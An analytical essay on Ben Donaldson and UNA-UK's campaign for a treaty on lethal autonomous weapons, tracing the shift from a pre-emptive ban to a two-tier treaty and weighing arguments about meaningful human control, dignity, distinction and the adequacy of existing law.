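# Ben Donaldson's case for a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons

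## Who is Ben Donaldson, and what treaty does he ask for?

Once a person activates them, lethal autonomous weapons use sensor data to select and attack targets without further human approval. Campaigners call them "killer robots". Governments have discussed them at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing a treaty, and they disagree over whether the laws of war already deal with them. Ben Donaldson, as head of campaigns at the United Nations Association – UK (UNA-UK), argued that new law was necessary. He wanted Britain to back a "legally binding instrument", the diplomats' term for a treaty or protocol that binds the states that join it.

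UNA-UK is a charity founded in 1945 that presses the British government to work through the UN. It is independent of the UN and takes no money from it. It works on autonomous weapons through Stop Killer Robots, a global coalition that UNA-UK and other non-governmental organisations set up in 2013. By May 2025, when it addressed diplomats in New York, the coalition represented over 270 organisations in more than 70 countries (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). UNA-UK hosts the coordinator of its British branch, the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (the UK campaign).

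Donaldson no longer appears to work for UNA-UK. An undated author biography, Just Security's *Ben Donaldson*, lists his UNA-UK post as past experience and describes him as a consultant to organisations that deal with the UN. He probably left between December 2021, when he signed a letter for UNA-UK, and November 2023, when a blog post on Rethinking Security's *Ben Donaldson* page introduced him as "of Spoiler Alert". He now writes about the choice of the next UN Secretary-General, and was reporting the Security Council's straw polls as late as 5 November 2026 (Donaldson 2026, in *1 for 8 Billion news*). UNA-UK's more recent statements on autonomous weapons are therefore not evidence of his views.

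Donaldson's own record on the treaty is short. He wrote a UNA-UK briefing with Fred Carver and Ellen Allde in September 2018. In March 2019 he made a statement to the Guardian, the only item in which he speaks alone. He then signed two joint letters to the Defence Secretary, Ben Wallace, in November 2020 and December 2021. The demand changed a good deal between the Guardian statement and the last letter, although the campaign kept using some of the old vocabulary.

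### Weapons, law and forum

Campaigners take their definition of an autonomous weapons system from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. In the ICRC's version of 12 May 2021, a person activates or launches the weapon, which then triggers its own strike when its sensor data fits a generalised "target profile". The user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

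This definition doesn't require artificial intelligence or a sophisticated machine. An anti-personnel landmine works on much the same principle, since it explodes under whoever steps on it, and Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) draws that parallel. The definition also covers more than "fully autonomous weapons", a phrase campaigners reserve for systems that select and attack targets without *meaningful human control*. They consider control meaningful, roughly, when the people using a weapon understand it and limit its targets, area and duration well enough to foresee its effects and answer for them. A weapon can therefore be autonomous in the ICRC's sense and still be under meaningful human control. Much of the confusion about what the campaign wants to ban comes from not distinguishing autonomous weapons from fully autonomous ones.

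International humanitarian law limits whom and what armed forces may attack and by what means. Two of its rules come up constantly. *Distinction* requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. *Proportionality* forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Both require judgement in changing circumstances. Donaldson, Carver and Allde pointed out in *Killer robots* (2018) that a legitimate target often differs from an illegitimate one only in behaviour. For example, a soldier may be surrendering, or a person without a uniform may be fighting.

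The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), in force since 1983, whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. It had 125 member states in 2018. It works by consensus, so even one government can block a new protocol that all the others want. Donaldson and colleagues reported an example in their 2018 briefing, published just after the CCW's August meeting. A majority of states at the meeting called for negotiations on new law, but a handful with advanced military hardware refused, so the meeting could recommend only that the CCW keep "exploring options".

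### The ban of 2018 and 2019

Donaldson, Carver and Allde wrote the briefing as a campaign document for UNA-UK's roughly 20,000 supporters, and closed by asking them to lobby their MPs. One page lists weapons with autonomous features, including a South Korean sentry gun and the Israeli Harop, a flying munition that its manufacturer says searches for, identifies and attacks targets. The briefing's central demand was a "pre-emptive ban", a prohibition that takes effect before armies start using the weapons.

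They argued for it on the grounds that killer robots seemed unable to comply with international humanitarian law, that earlier prohibitions had reduced the use of other weapons, and that a complicated subject needed clear rules. They also had a good precedent for banning a weapon in advance. States adopted the CCW's own 1995 protocol on blinding lasers before any army had used such a weapon.

The authors' legal argument is weaker than their conclusion suggests. They wrote that it was "unclear" how far a machine could make the judgements that distinction and proportionality require, but a few paragraphs later they relied on the "apparent inability" of killer robots to obey the law. They had argued only that there was a risk that the technology for killing would mature sooner than any technology for deciding whether to kill. That risk can justify a precautionary ban, but it doesn't show that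 the weapons are bound to break the law.

The ban covered only weapons that would select and attack targets without the need for meaningful human control. Donaldson and his co-authors acknowledged that many existing weapons had some autonomy or automation, and they proposed no separate rules for those. But they worried about where governments would draw the line. In 2017 the Ministry of Defence had defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent", and they objected that a threshold that high would allow weapons with a highly controversial degree of autonomy.

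Little of this was unique to UNA-UK. The authors thanked Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the global coalition, and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law. Donaldson was still asking for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons when he spoke to the Guardian in March 2019, while CCW delegates were meeting in Geneva. That same week Wareham (2019), in *Statement on Options for Future Work*, asked those delegates for a treaty to prohibit systems that can select and engage targets without meaningful human control. She also wanted the treaty to include a general principle that states should keep such control over the use of force, and this principle soon became much more important.

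### From one prohibition to two tiers

In November 2019 the global coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published a treaty outline called *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*. Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, prepared it with her students. The outline begins with a much wider scope than the 2018 ban. The treaty would apply to every weapon in which sensor processing, rather than a person, determines the target. Docherty made the scope broad because a narrow definition might leave out problematic technology.

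Within that scope the outline has three layers:

- A general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. It attaches to conduct rather than to particular hardware, so it would extend to policing as well as war, and to technology that nobody has yet invented.
- Prohibitions on systems that are unacceptable by their nature. The main example is a system too complex for its users to understand, whose effects they can neither predict nor explain.
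- Positive obligations for all the remaining systems, such as making sure that operators understand the weapon before they activate it, setting minimum standards of reliability, or limiting how long and over what area it may operate.

This two-tier treaty prohibits some autonomous weapons outright and regulates the rest. The overarching general obligation guides how states interpret both tiers.

Docherty suggested, more tentatively, that the treaty "could" also ban systems that select human beings as targets, even if those systems are under meaningful human control. This went beyond the 2018 briefing, which objected only to a lack of control. The idea drew on a paper on target profiles that Moyes had published in August 2019. It rests on human dignity, because such a weapon would represent people by data such as weight, heat or sound, and kill them on that basis.

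The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots put this design to the British government in September 2020, in its *submission to the 2020 Integrated Review* (2020), a response to the government's review of foreign and defence policy. UNA-UK sent it on the coalition's behalf, with a note at the top that individual members may not endorse every point. Donaldson's name is not on it. The campaign dropped the earlier, tentative "could" and recommended a broad scope over sensor-based weapons, positive obligations for most of them, and categorical prohibitions on systems "that target people and that cannot be meaningfully controlled by a human".

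It makes sense to read that last phrase as prohibiting weapons with either fault, because the footnote refers readers to the 2019 outline, which treats the two as separate categories. An accurate and well-supervised machine for shooting people would then be illegal. It would be legal if the phrase prohibited only weapons with both faults, as it seems to on a quick reading.

Two months later Donaldson endorsed part of this programme by signing the November 2020 letter. The other ten named signatories included Moyes and Maiara Folly, then the coordinator of the UK campaign. Much of the letter consists of questions to Wallace, including whether policy had changed now that the head of the armed forces was speculating about an army of 120,000 in which 30,000 "might be robots". On the treaty, the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) said that meaningful human control requires positive obligations,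 including control over where and for how long a system operates and how its targets are specified. The signatories looked forward to negotiations on a legal framework that "prohibits and restricts" these weapons, but did not ask for a separate prohibition on systems that target people.

That demand came first in the letter of 3 December 2021, which Donaldson and four others signed for the steering committee of the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. *The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robot's letter to Government* (2021) called on Britain to support an instrument that would prohibit the development of weapons "capable of targeting humans autonomously" and secure meaningful human control over all weapons systems through further prohibitions and positive obligations. This is the fullest description of the treaty that carries Donaldson's signature.

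### What the Red Cross added

The ICRC published a very similar proposal in May 2021, between the two letters. It recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those "designed or used to apply force against persons". For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use, for example by allowing them only where no civilians are present. It also wants people to supervise the weapons and be able to step in and switch them off.

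The UK campaign had adopted its two tiers eight months earlier, so they did not come from the ICRC. The ICRC contributed detail and, above all, standing. The December 2021 signatories cited it, along with the UN Secretary-General and 69 states, as a supporter of a new binding instrument. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told Defense One (2021) that many states would probably take their cues from the ICRC. He called its approach nuanced, with elements from the advocacy groups and from the United States, which had stressed compliance with existing law. He also expected the debate to turn to what terms such as "unpredictable" mean.

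The ICRC and the 2021 letter already differ in their wording on weapons that target people. The ICRC's wording covers weapons designed or used to fire at people, while the letter's covers any weapon capable of it. For example, a warship's crew might use a gun turret only against incoming drones, even though its sensors and software could also pick out a human figure. The letter's wording would seem to prohibit developing that turret. The ICRC's would allow it, within limits, as long as nobody designed it or used it to fire at people. The letter does not discuss such cases, and negotiators would have to settle them.

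### Is it still a ban?

The two-tier treaty would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The first tier would prohibit a sentry gun that fires at people based on their heat signature, however reliable it was. It would also prohibit any weapon whose behaviour its users could not foresee. Under the second tier, a munition that finds and strikes radar sets could stay in service, provided its operators understood it and kept it within a set area and time.

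The treaty Donaldson now asks for is more permissive than the ban he asked for in 2018 in that it sets out the terms on which many autonomous weapons remain lawful. It is also stricter in two ways. It puts duties on states for weapons that the earlier ban would not have covered, and it prohibits systems that target people even when a human is properly in control.

The campaigners have been slow to update their language to match the two-tier proposal. The September 2020 submission set out both tiers but still used the phrase "a ban on lethal autonomous weapons". On its campaign page *Killer robots*, UNA-UK asks for a "binding treaty to prohibit killer robots", which is accurate only if "killer robots" means just the prohibited classes. Neither of the letters Donaldson signed uses the word "ban".

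By February 2025 the UK campaign was disowning the word "ban", at least for the treaty as a whole. Its report on a roundtable in Parliament, which UNA-UK republished without mentioning Donaldson, says that the treaty would not be an outright ban on the use of these weapons but a framework within which states could develop them under agreed norms. That corrects the old slogan but goes slightly too far. The report also mentions only "controls" on weapons that decide for themselves to target people, whereas the 2021 letter had demanded a prohibition. This looks more like loose drafting for an audience of MPs than a change of policy. *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an article from 2024, lists both prohibitions among the global coalition's demands, and in March 2026 the ICRC (2026) was still insisting that a new instrument "must prohibit" anti-personnel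 autonomous weapons.

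## What is meaningful human control, and why ban weapons that target people?

Donaldson and his fellow signatories wrote to Ben Wallace in November 2020, worried that the British government's papers on human control seemed to concentrate on research and development. The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots agreed that people should be involved throughout a weapon's life, but wanted more attention to "actual, specific battlefield decisions". It wanted limits on location, duration and targets that would apply when soldiers used a weapon.

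Timing matters because designers can't know where a commander will send a weapon. Suppose a munition reliably picks out tanks when its manufacturer tests it in a desert. A commander who releases it over farmland at harvest time needs to know whether it will attack a combine harvester, and can't learn this from the desert tests.

Users also have to understand what the machine will do. In the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Laura Nolan, a software engineer who has worked with the campaign, gave peers an example she had heard from a safety researcher at MIT. A navy pilot on a training exercise loaded a dummy missile, selected its tube and fired. Although nothing had malfunctioned, the pilot launched a live missile, because a simple automatic system on the aircraft switched to another tube when it detected that one was blocked.

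The government's account of control is closer to the campaign's than the slogans suggest. In 2022 ministers told peers that a person need not supervise a weapon in real time, because control can also be "exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters". In UNA-UK's *Summary of recent UK parliamentary engagement on autonomous weapons*, the UK campaign accepted that limits on time, area and type of target can be part of meaningful control, alongside supervision, but replied that what mattered was where those limits are set. It suggested that parliamentarians ask whether users must understand the effects a system will have in the particular place where they use it.

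### Four weapons under the two-tier treaty

A missile-defence system and three weapons from the 2018 briefing suggest where those lines might fall. Richard Moyes of Article 36, who was then coordinating the global coalition, discussed most of them with the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in June 2023.

A missile-defence system monitors an area of sky and fires when a radar signature matches a stored profile. That makes it an autonomous weapon, but Moyes considered such systems effectively controlled, and the treaty would allow them within limits. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who gave evidence beside him, described a harder case, the German system MANTIS, which shoots down mortar shells and, according to its manufacturer, can also locate where they came from. If it automatically fired back at that spot, it might hit a village. It would be aiming at a location, so the ban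 on targeting people might not apply. But it would probably fail the test of control because its operators couldn't foresee who would be there.

The *Harop* can search from the air for a long time, and Moyes put it "on the boundaries" of what is acceptable. Its operator becomes less able to predict what it will hit as the search area and flight time grow and the target profile becomes more complicated. Moyes did not say how many hours or square kilometres would be too many. Even a simple profile, such as a military radar, leaves some risk, because the radar could be on a hospital roof, as Noel Sharkey pointed out. Moyes would ban any weapon that keeps learning what to attack after launch, because its operator could not know what would trigger a strike.

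The briefing by Donaldson and colleagues probably makes *Storm Shadow*, a cruise missile, sound more alarming than it would be under the treaty. They quoted descriptions of its "fully autonomous guidance" and noted that nobody can redirect it or order it to self-destruct after launch. If it can't find its target and the risk to bystanders is high, it flies to a preset crash point. But it seems to fall outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, because the attackers choose the target before launch and the missile only finds its own way there. It would come closer to meeting the definition if its target matching were so loose that it might hit a similar building nearby.

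The *South Korean sentry gun* is the clearest candidate for prohibition. Samsung's website once described it as a replacement for human guards. According to Moyes, such guns on the Korean border can target people autonomously, but nobody was using them that way in 2023. He would ban that use, and he told a peer that he would still do so if North Korea built an identical system. As with the warship's turret, the case is less clear if the autonomous mode stays off and a soldier approves every shot. The wording of the December 2021 letter seems to cover such a gun, but Moyes objected only to the autonomous mode.

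### Does a machine offend dignity more than a shell does?

The December 2021 letter gives two reasons for banning systems that target people: such systems offend human dignity, and nobody could ensure that they distinguish civilians from combatants. The concern about biased recognition comes from later campaign texts that do not carry Donaldson's name.

The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots objected on grounds of dignity to "reducing people to objects to be sensed and killed or injured by machines", which it called "digital dehumanisation". Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) expands on this objection, arguing that no algorithm can recognise a human being as a human being or understand what it means to end a life, so a decision to kill can be morally justifiable only if a human makes it.

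An unguided artillery shell cannot understand any of this either, and it is hard to see how killing people with one respects them more. Amanda Sharkey supports a ban, but she took this problem seriously in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018). She found several senses in which autonomous weapons violate dignity, but most of them apply to other weapons too. For instance, if causing extreme suffering violates dignity, then chemical and nuclear weapons violate it as well. Only the objection to "death by algorithm" is specific to autonomous weapons, and people disagree too much about what dignity means for that objection to justify a ban on its own. A later paper, *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (2022), makes the difficulty more precise. Supporters of a ban need a property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons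 have, and that always violates dignity, but they have not agreed on one.

The campaign's best answer is that a gunner decides to fire at somebody, whereas nobody decides that the sentry gun should kill this particular person. That distinguishes the sentry gun from a sniper, but it is less convincing for a gunner who shells a map square from miles away, knowing that enemy soldiers are somewhere in it. That gunner chooses a place and a time and leaves who is hit to chance, much as the commander who switches on a sentry gun leaves it to a sensor.

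A ban doesn't have to rest on a wrong unique to autonomous weapons, though. Most states have already outlawed anti-personnel landmines, and Moyes recalled that the negotiators of the mine ban rejected proposals to make mines acceptable by adding technology. He also conceded that a rule against targeting people would go beyond interpreting existing law, and called it a precautionary, "socially based" line. Sparrow reaches a similar position through philosophy in *Robots and respect*, arguing that the grounds for calling these weapons evil in themselves are weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to demand a prohibition.

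Others think human soldiers bring something valuable to war even when machines follow the rules. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, oppose autonomous weapons even if they obey the law better than people. Noel Sharkey told peers about US marines in Afghanistan who had trapped some insurgents in an alley and raised their guns. When the marines saw that the insurgents were carrying a coffin, they took off their helmets and let them pass. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, doubts that this sort of mercy makes war more humane overall, because soldiers also bring anger, fear and prejudice. He asks what the moral argument against machines would be if they killed fewer civilians. Whether they would is partly a factual question, which can't be settled by appealing to dignity.

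### Telling combatants from civilians

The second reason looks more solid, because it appeals to a rule that every army already accepts. An invented example shows how hard the rule is to satisfy. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 people in an area are combatants, and a weapon's classifier is right 99% of the time for both groups. On average, it correctly flags 9.9 combatants and wrongly flags 1% of the 990 civilians, which is also 9.9 people. About half of the people it attacks would therefore be civilians.

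If 500 of the 1,000 people were combatants, the same classifier would flag 495 of them and about 5 civilians, so only 1 victim in 100 would be a civilian. The danger depends on who is in the area as much as on the machine, which is a good reason to limit where such weapons operate. But the example doesn't show that humans do better, because a soldier who was right 99% of the time would, at first glance, pick out just as many civilians.

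Real accuracy figures are also harder to interpret than the example assumes. Taniel Yusef, who signed both letters with Donaldson, told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that two systems with "80% accuracy" might not be equally good, because the figure depends on who labelled the data and where the programmers set the threshold for a match. A slightly different threshold can cause a system to identify a child as a target. People are harder to profile than large metal objects, and whether someone is a lawful target can change in an instant. Moyes pointed out that carrying a gun does not by itself make someone a lawful target. Enemies also adapt. Noel Sharkey said that if designers designed a weapon to spare people with coffins, every insurgent would carry one.

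Heller replies that critics exaggerate how much insight the law demands. Its categories mostly depend on things soldiers can see, such as a uniform, a white flag or raised hands. That is why soldiers can apply them, and a machine might learn to do the same. He admits that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns, and that machines may never match soldiers in close fighting in cities. He expects them to do well much sooner in the air and at sea.

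That is a fair objection to the 2021 letter, which treated compliance as impossible to ensure. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) makes the more careful claim that it is "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It counts wounded and surrendering soldiers among those at risk. This judgement concerns current and foreseeable conditions, and better technology could overturn it.

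Supporters of a ban disagree about how to handle that weakness. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, want campaigners to put dignity first, because an argument from distinction implies that the weapons become acceptable once they can tell civilians from combatants. Amanda Sharkey prefers the technical argument and sees no good reason to expect machines to acquire the necessary moral understanding. She wrote that in 2018, and eight years of rapid progress in AI have made such forecasts less reliable. The campaign sensibly uses both arguments, but if a weapon proved better than soldiers at sparing civilians, only the arguments from dignity and precaution would remain.

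### Biased recognition

Moyes warned peers that a weapon trained to recognise combatants might, by accident or design, learn to associate them with a certain skin colour, age or sex. People have already made that mistake without autonomous weapons. He said the US drone programme had sometimes counted men killed near a strike as military casualties because of their sex and age. In May 2025, Stop Killer Robots went further, telling diplomats that anti-personnel systems would "inevitably" harm marginalised groups disproportionately.

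"Inevitably" is too strong. A sentry gun that fires at any warm, human-sized body needn't target one ethnic group more than another, although such indiscriminate fire would be worse. Heller adds that soldiers are biased too, and that researchers have reduced bias in AI systems outside the military. Bias is a strong reason to distrust weapons that sort people by appearance, but on its own it might justify strict testing rather than a ban.

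### Tanks and fences

The campaign's distinction between targeting people and targeting objects is most awkward when the objects contain people. In August 2026 the ICRC proposed a ban on weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 mine ban treaty. The ban would not cover a munition that recognises tanks, even though such a munition kills the crew. The ICRC lists tanks and warships among the objects that autonomous weapons should be allowed to attack, because they are military by nature and there is less risk of hitting something civilian. A bus carrying troops is different because it may be carrying civilians again by the time of the strike.

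Banning weapons that target people makes good sense as a way of protecting civilians, but less sense as a defence of dignity. A weapon that targets a tank does not reduce the crew to data, because it does not detect them at all, but that is probably no more respectful to them.

A gun guarding a fenced perimeter creates the opposite difficulty, because most of the problem of distinction disappears if the fence and warning signs keep civilians out. Stop Killer Robots replies that marking and fencing cannot remove the problem entirely, since a lost child or a surrendering soldier could still walk into range. Moyes objected that such zones make civilians responsible for staying out of danger. These are real harms, but they are much smaller than the harm of using the same gun in a town. The case for banning the perimeter gun depends mainly on dignity and on the fear that armies would also use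 it elsewhere.

### Is "meaningful" too vague?

Yusef complained to peers that the British phrase "context-appropriate" doesn't specify which contexts count, who decides what is appropriate, or how anyone would verify it. Nearly the same questions apply to "meaningful". But vagueness doesn't disqualify a legal standard. Proportionality depends on the word "excessive", and armies still train officers to apply it.

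The Pentagon's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is no better. It does allow for the different arrangements that a missile-defence crew and a drone operator need. But it leaves open what level is appropriate, and a commander could exercise judgement before launch yet have no influence over the weapon afterwards. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the United States rejected "human control" in Geneva and suggested "good faith human judgement and care". Good faith concerns the commander's sincerity, and a sincere commander can still release a weapon that nobody understands.

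The duties attached to the phrase matter more. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) accepts either "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control", provided that the text explicitly bans systems that inherently lack it. The second phrase comes from the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the CCW's expert group, the GGE on LAWS. The draft calls on states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself, and to ensure that it can be deactivated or can disable itself. Donaldson asked for much the same controls in his 2020 letter. But the draft says only that states "should" apply them, and it sets no numerical limits.

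The expert group adopted a later version by consensus in September 2026, but states still disagreed about human control. Days later, Russia called human control important but said that states should choose its "forms and methods" for themselves, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye insists that the references to control create no new legal standard. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the states had still not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty when their conference ended that November.

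### Software that recommends targets

All these definitions concern weapons that attack without further approval, but some of the most controversial military AI instead recommends targets for a person to approve. At a Westminster roundtable in 2025, Andy Bailey of the UK campaign cited Lavender, a system reportedly used by Israel in Gaza, which uses personal data to give individuals a "strike score". Palantir's Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran that began in February 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

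A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Many teams may have worked in parallel, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on each decision, but it suggests how much pressure such software can put on the people who approve its suggestions. One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to press reports, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. If the intelligence was out of date, even a careful officer might have approved the strike.

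People also defer to machines when they have plenty of time. Nolan admitted to peers that she had put a bug into her own code the week before by accepting a change ChatGPT suggested in a poor review. She did so even though she knew about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestions too readily. According to UNA-UK, the panellists at the Westminster roundtable all agreed that an operator with only seconds to approve a target does not have meaningful control.

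The treaty might not cover that operator. The December 2025 draft applies to systems that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator", and pressing an approval button looks like intervention. An earlier draft closed this gap by including weapons that need only "nominal human input" after activation. Article 36 (2024) supported that sentence as a guard against loopholes, but the December 2025 draft omits it. Article 36 (2025) also worried that the words "integrated combination" might suggest a single physical unit, when a weapon's functions can be spread across several. The December draft now says "functionally integrated" combination, which helps with dispersed systems but doesn't address rushed approval.

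The 2021 letter's demand for human control over all weapons systems is broader. Under that wording, a person would need enough time and information to reject the target before a missile could be fired on Lavender's recommendation. To keep that protection, negotiators will have to write it into the treaty separately or restore the sentence about nominal input.

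## Is existing law enough?

British governments have accepted throughout this debate that people should oversee weapons. They object to the treaty Donaldson wanted mainly because they think the laws of war already set the necessary limits.

Donaldson and colleagues argued in 2018 that existing law was not enough. They considered proportionality a matter of moral, legal and operational judgement in a situation that keeps changing. They feared that machines might be able to kill before they could make such judgements, and so might be more "trigger happy" than people and make war crimes more likely. Afterwards, the people who had deployed the weapon, programmed it or supplied its data might blame one another or the robot, and all escape punishment. Commanders might also send robots to do things that they would hesitate to do themselves. Donaldson and colleagues therefore wanted states to prohibit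 the weapons in advance rather than rely on prosecuting individuals after an atrocity.

Uncertainty about whether killer robots can obey the existing rules is arguably a better reason for new law than the briefing's stronger claim that they had an "apparent inability" to do so. Existing law already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, so if killer robots could never comply, using them would already be illegal. The government could then reply that a treaty would mostly repeat existing law, though it might add a ban on making and selling them. But if nobody knows whether a weapon can comply, existing law largely leaves each government to decide for itself, and a ministry that has spent years developing the weapon has a strong incentive to decide that it can.

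### A definition that excluded almost everything

In May 2018 the Foreign Office replied to a letter from UNA-UK and others that existing international humanitarian law was sufficient. *UK must adopt cooperative approach to stop development of killer robots*, by UNA-UK, complained that Britain had missed an opportunity to draw a "red line". This complaint didn't really answer the legal point, because it identified nothing harmful that existing law allowed. The briefing Donaldson co-wrote that September went further by warning about impunity.

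By 2019 the British government was saying that a ban would be premature while states had no agreed definition of the weapons. UNA-UK had already pointed out that Britain was one of the obstacles to agreeing on a definition. The Ministry of Defence's 2017 definition required a machine to understand "higher-level intent" and to choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. The international relations scholar Christian Enemark, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, contrasted this with the much broader American definition of 2012, which is similar to the ICRC's.

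The Israeli Harpy flies over a large area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it and explodes. It is autonomous by the American definition because it needs no link to an operator. But it was not autonomous by the British definition, because it doesn't understand anyone's intent. A ministry using the British definition could promise never to develop autonomous weapons and still buy the Harpy.

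In April 2018 a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence called the UK's definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. It warned that this hampered attempts to agree on an international definition, and gave ministers until December to revise the wording. The ministry replied in June that it had "no plans to change" it. Yet its doctrine acknowledged that other countries used different definitions, and in November 2017 a defence minister, Mark Lancaster, had said that the task was "absolutely to get an internationally agreed definition". UNA-UK was right to call this obstructive, because a government can't easily cite the lack of an agreed definition while refusing to move towards other governments' definitions.

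In its policy of June 2022, the ministry dropped the language about intent and declared it unacceptable for weapons to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, welcomed the end of the "sci-fi-esque" definition but found the new phrase vague, as Yusef later did. The policy did not mention limits on duration or area, or whether a machine may fire automatically at people.

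The new standard also made the government's assurances circular. The Financial Times article *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* quotes a 2024 submission to the UN in which the government said Britain has no fully autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. If the ministry decides what involvement is appropriate, it is hard to see how it could ever find that one of its weapons met this definition.

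### "Counterproductive" and "undefined"

In an undated statement, UNA-UK quotes a different objection from the Ministry of Defence, which argued that new technology could help armies obey the law and protect people who are not fighting, so a treaty that hampered its legitimate development "would be counterproductive". The ministry's reply probably dates from between December 2020 and November 2021, because UNA-UK's statement links to a call for a ban in the House of Commons, apparently the one an MP made in December 2020, and describes UN talks in November 2021 as upcoming. If so, the ministry was probably answering the letter Donaldson signed in November 2020.

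UNA-UK responded that banning killer robots need not stop technology that protects civilians, and reasonably asked the ministry to publish any research on how a treaty would affect such technology. Software that warns a pilot about a nearby school doesn't attack anything, so the treaty wouldn't restrict it. The ministry's objection is stronger for a weapon that attacks people more accurately than soldiers do, because a ban on systems that target people would prohibit that weapon too.

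In 2022 ministers told the Bishop of Oxford that a treaty "would have to ban undefined systems", which would affect "legitimate research". In an analysis published by UNA-UK, the UK campaign replied that states negotiate in order to agree on definitions, and that the government would also have to write some of its own because it had already declared certain systems unacceptable.

On research, the campaign noted that the government wanted new legislation for autonomous ships, to stop regulatory hurdles from slowing innovation. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a prohibition would add a hurdle rather than remove one. That May, Lord Browne, a former Defence Secretary, had made a better argument when he told peers that British industry needed international regulation for guidance.

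### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

The ministry's point about protecting civilians has a serious argument behind it, whose best-known advocate is the American roboticist Ronald Arkin. Like Heller, he points to soldiers' fear and anger. A sentry who sees a car speeding towards a checkpoint may fire because he could be killed if he waits. A robot feels no fear and its owners can accept losing it, so they can program it to hold fire for longer. Arkin expects machines to do better than people, whose record is poor, but not to be perfect.

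Enemark finds this kind of argument "intuitively appealing" and notes that, if it is right, governments would seem to have a duty to pursue the improvement for the sake of future victims. But he objects that it compares machines with how badly soldiers have behaved rather than how well they could behave, so the standard for machines would fall if soldiers' conduct got worse. Machines might also reduce the unjust harm in each incident but increase the total by making conflicts escalate faster than people can follow. This is a serious worry, but like Arkin's claim, it is a forecast.

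Arkin's argument also counts only against banning accurate weapons that target people. The treaty's requirements that commanders understand their weapons and limit where those weapons operate would be sensible even for a robot that was good at holding fire.

Proportionality is harder to automate than restraint. Suppose a commander sends a munition after an ammunition truck on an empty road, and the truck stops beside a bus queue. The munition might use its camera to count the dozen people waiting. But it would also have to assess how much the truck matters at that moment, which depends on whether the troops it supplies are about to attack or have already surrendered. Enemark argues that we can't settle such questions with arithmetic, because a human life and a military objective have no common measure.

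Human commanders have no common measure either, but they can make a judgement and answer for it. They can also make part of it in advance, for example by programming the munition to abort if it detects more than two people within 50 metres of the truck. On a quiet road that might be reasonable for an hour. After a day the truck may no longer be worth even two lives, but the munition would still apply the same limit. The example supports what Donaldson and his co-authors wrote about changing circumstances, but it also shows that a machine doesn't have to make the whole judgement itself.

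### Reviews, commanders and blame

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from which the campaign group takes its name, requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. British ministers said in 2022 that the results of these reviews are used in writing the instructions for each system. A careful reviewer could reject a sentry gun that can't recognise surrender, or restrict the munition in the example to open roads.

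In the analysis UNA-UK published, the campaign objects that these reviews "are not transparent". Each state examines its own weapons, and outsiders can't check how strict it was. Manufacturers aren't obliged to make their products comply with the law of war, so a defence ministry may discover a legal problem only after it has spent heavily on a system. It would then have to choose between an expensive redesign and a legal risk.

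Defenders of existing law also rely on commanders. According to a UK Parliament transcript, a witness told peers that the armed forces already train people to consider a weapon's characteristics alongside humanitarian law and their rules of engagement, so this was "not a new task". The witness thought users could be told what an autonomous weapon can and can't do, and could use it with a "very low, albeit not zero" probability of error. That is plausible for a weapon that behaves in much the same way every time, but less plausible for one its own designers can't fully explain, which is the kind the treaty's first tier would prohibit.

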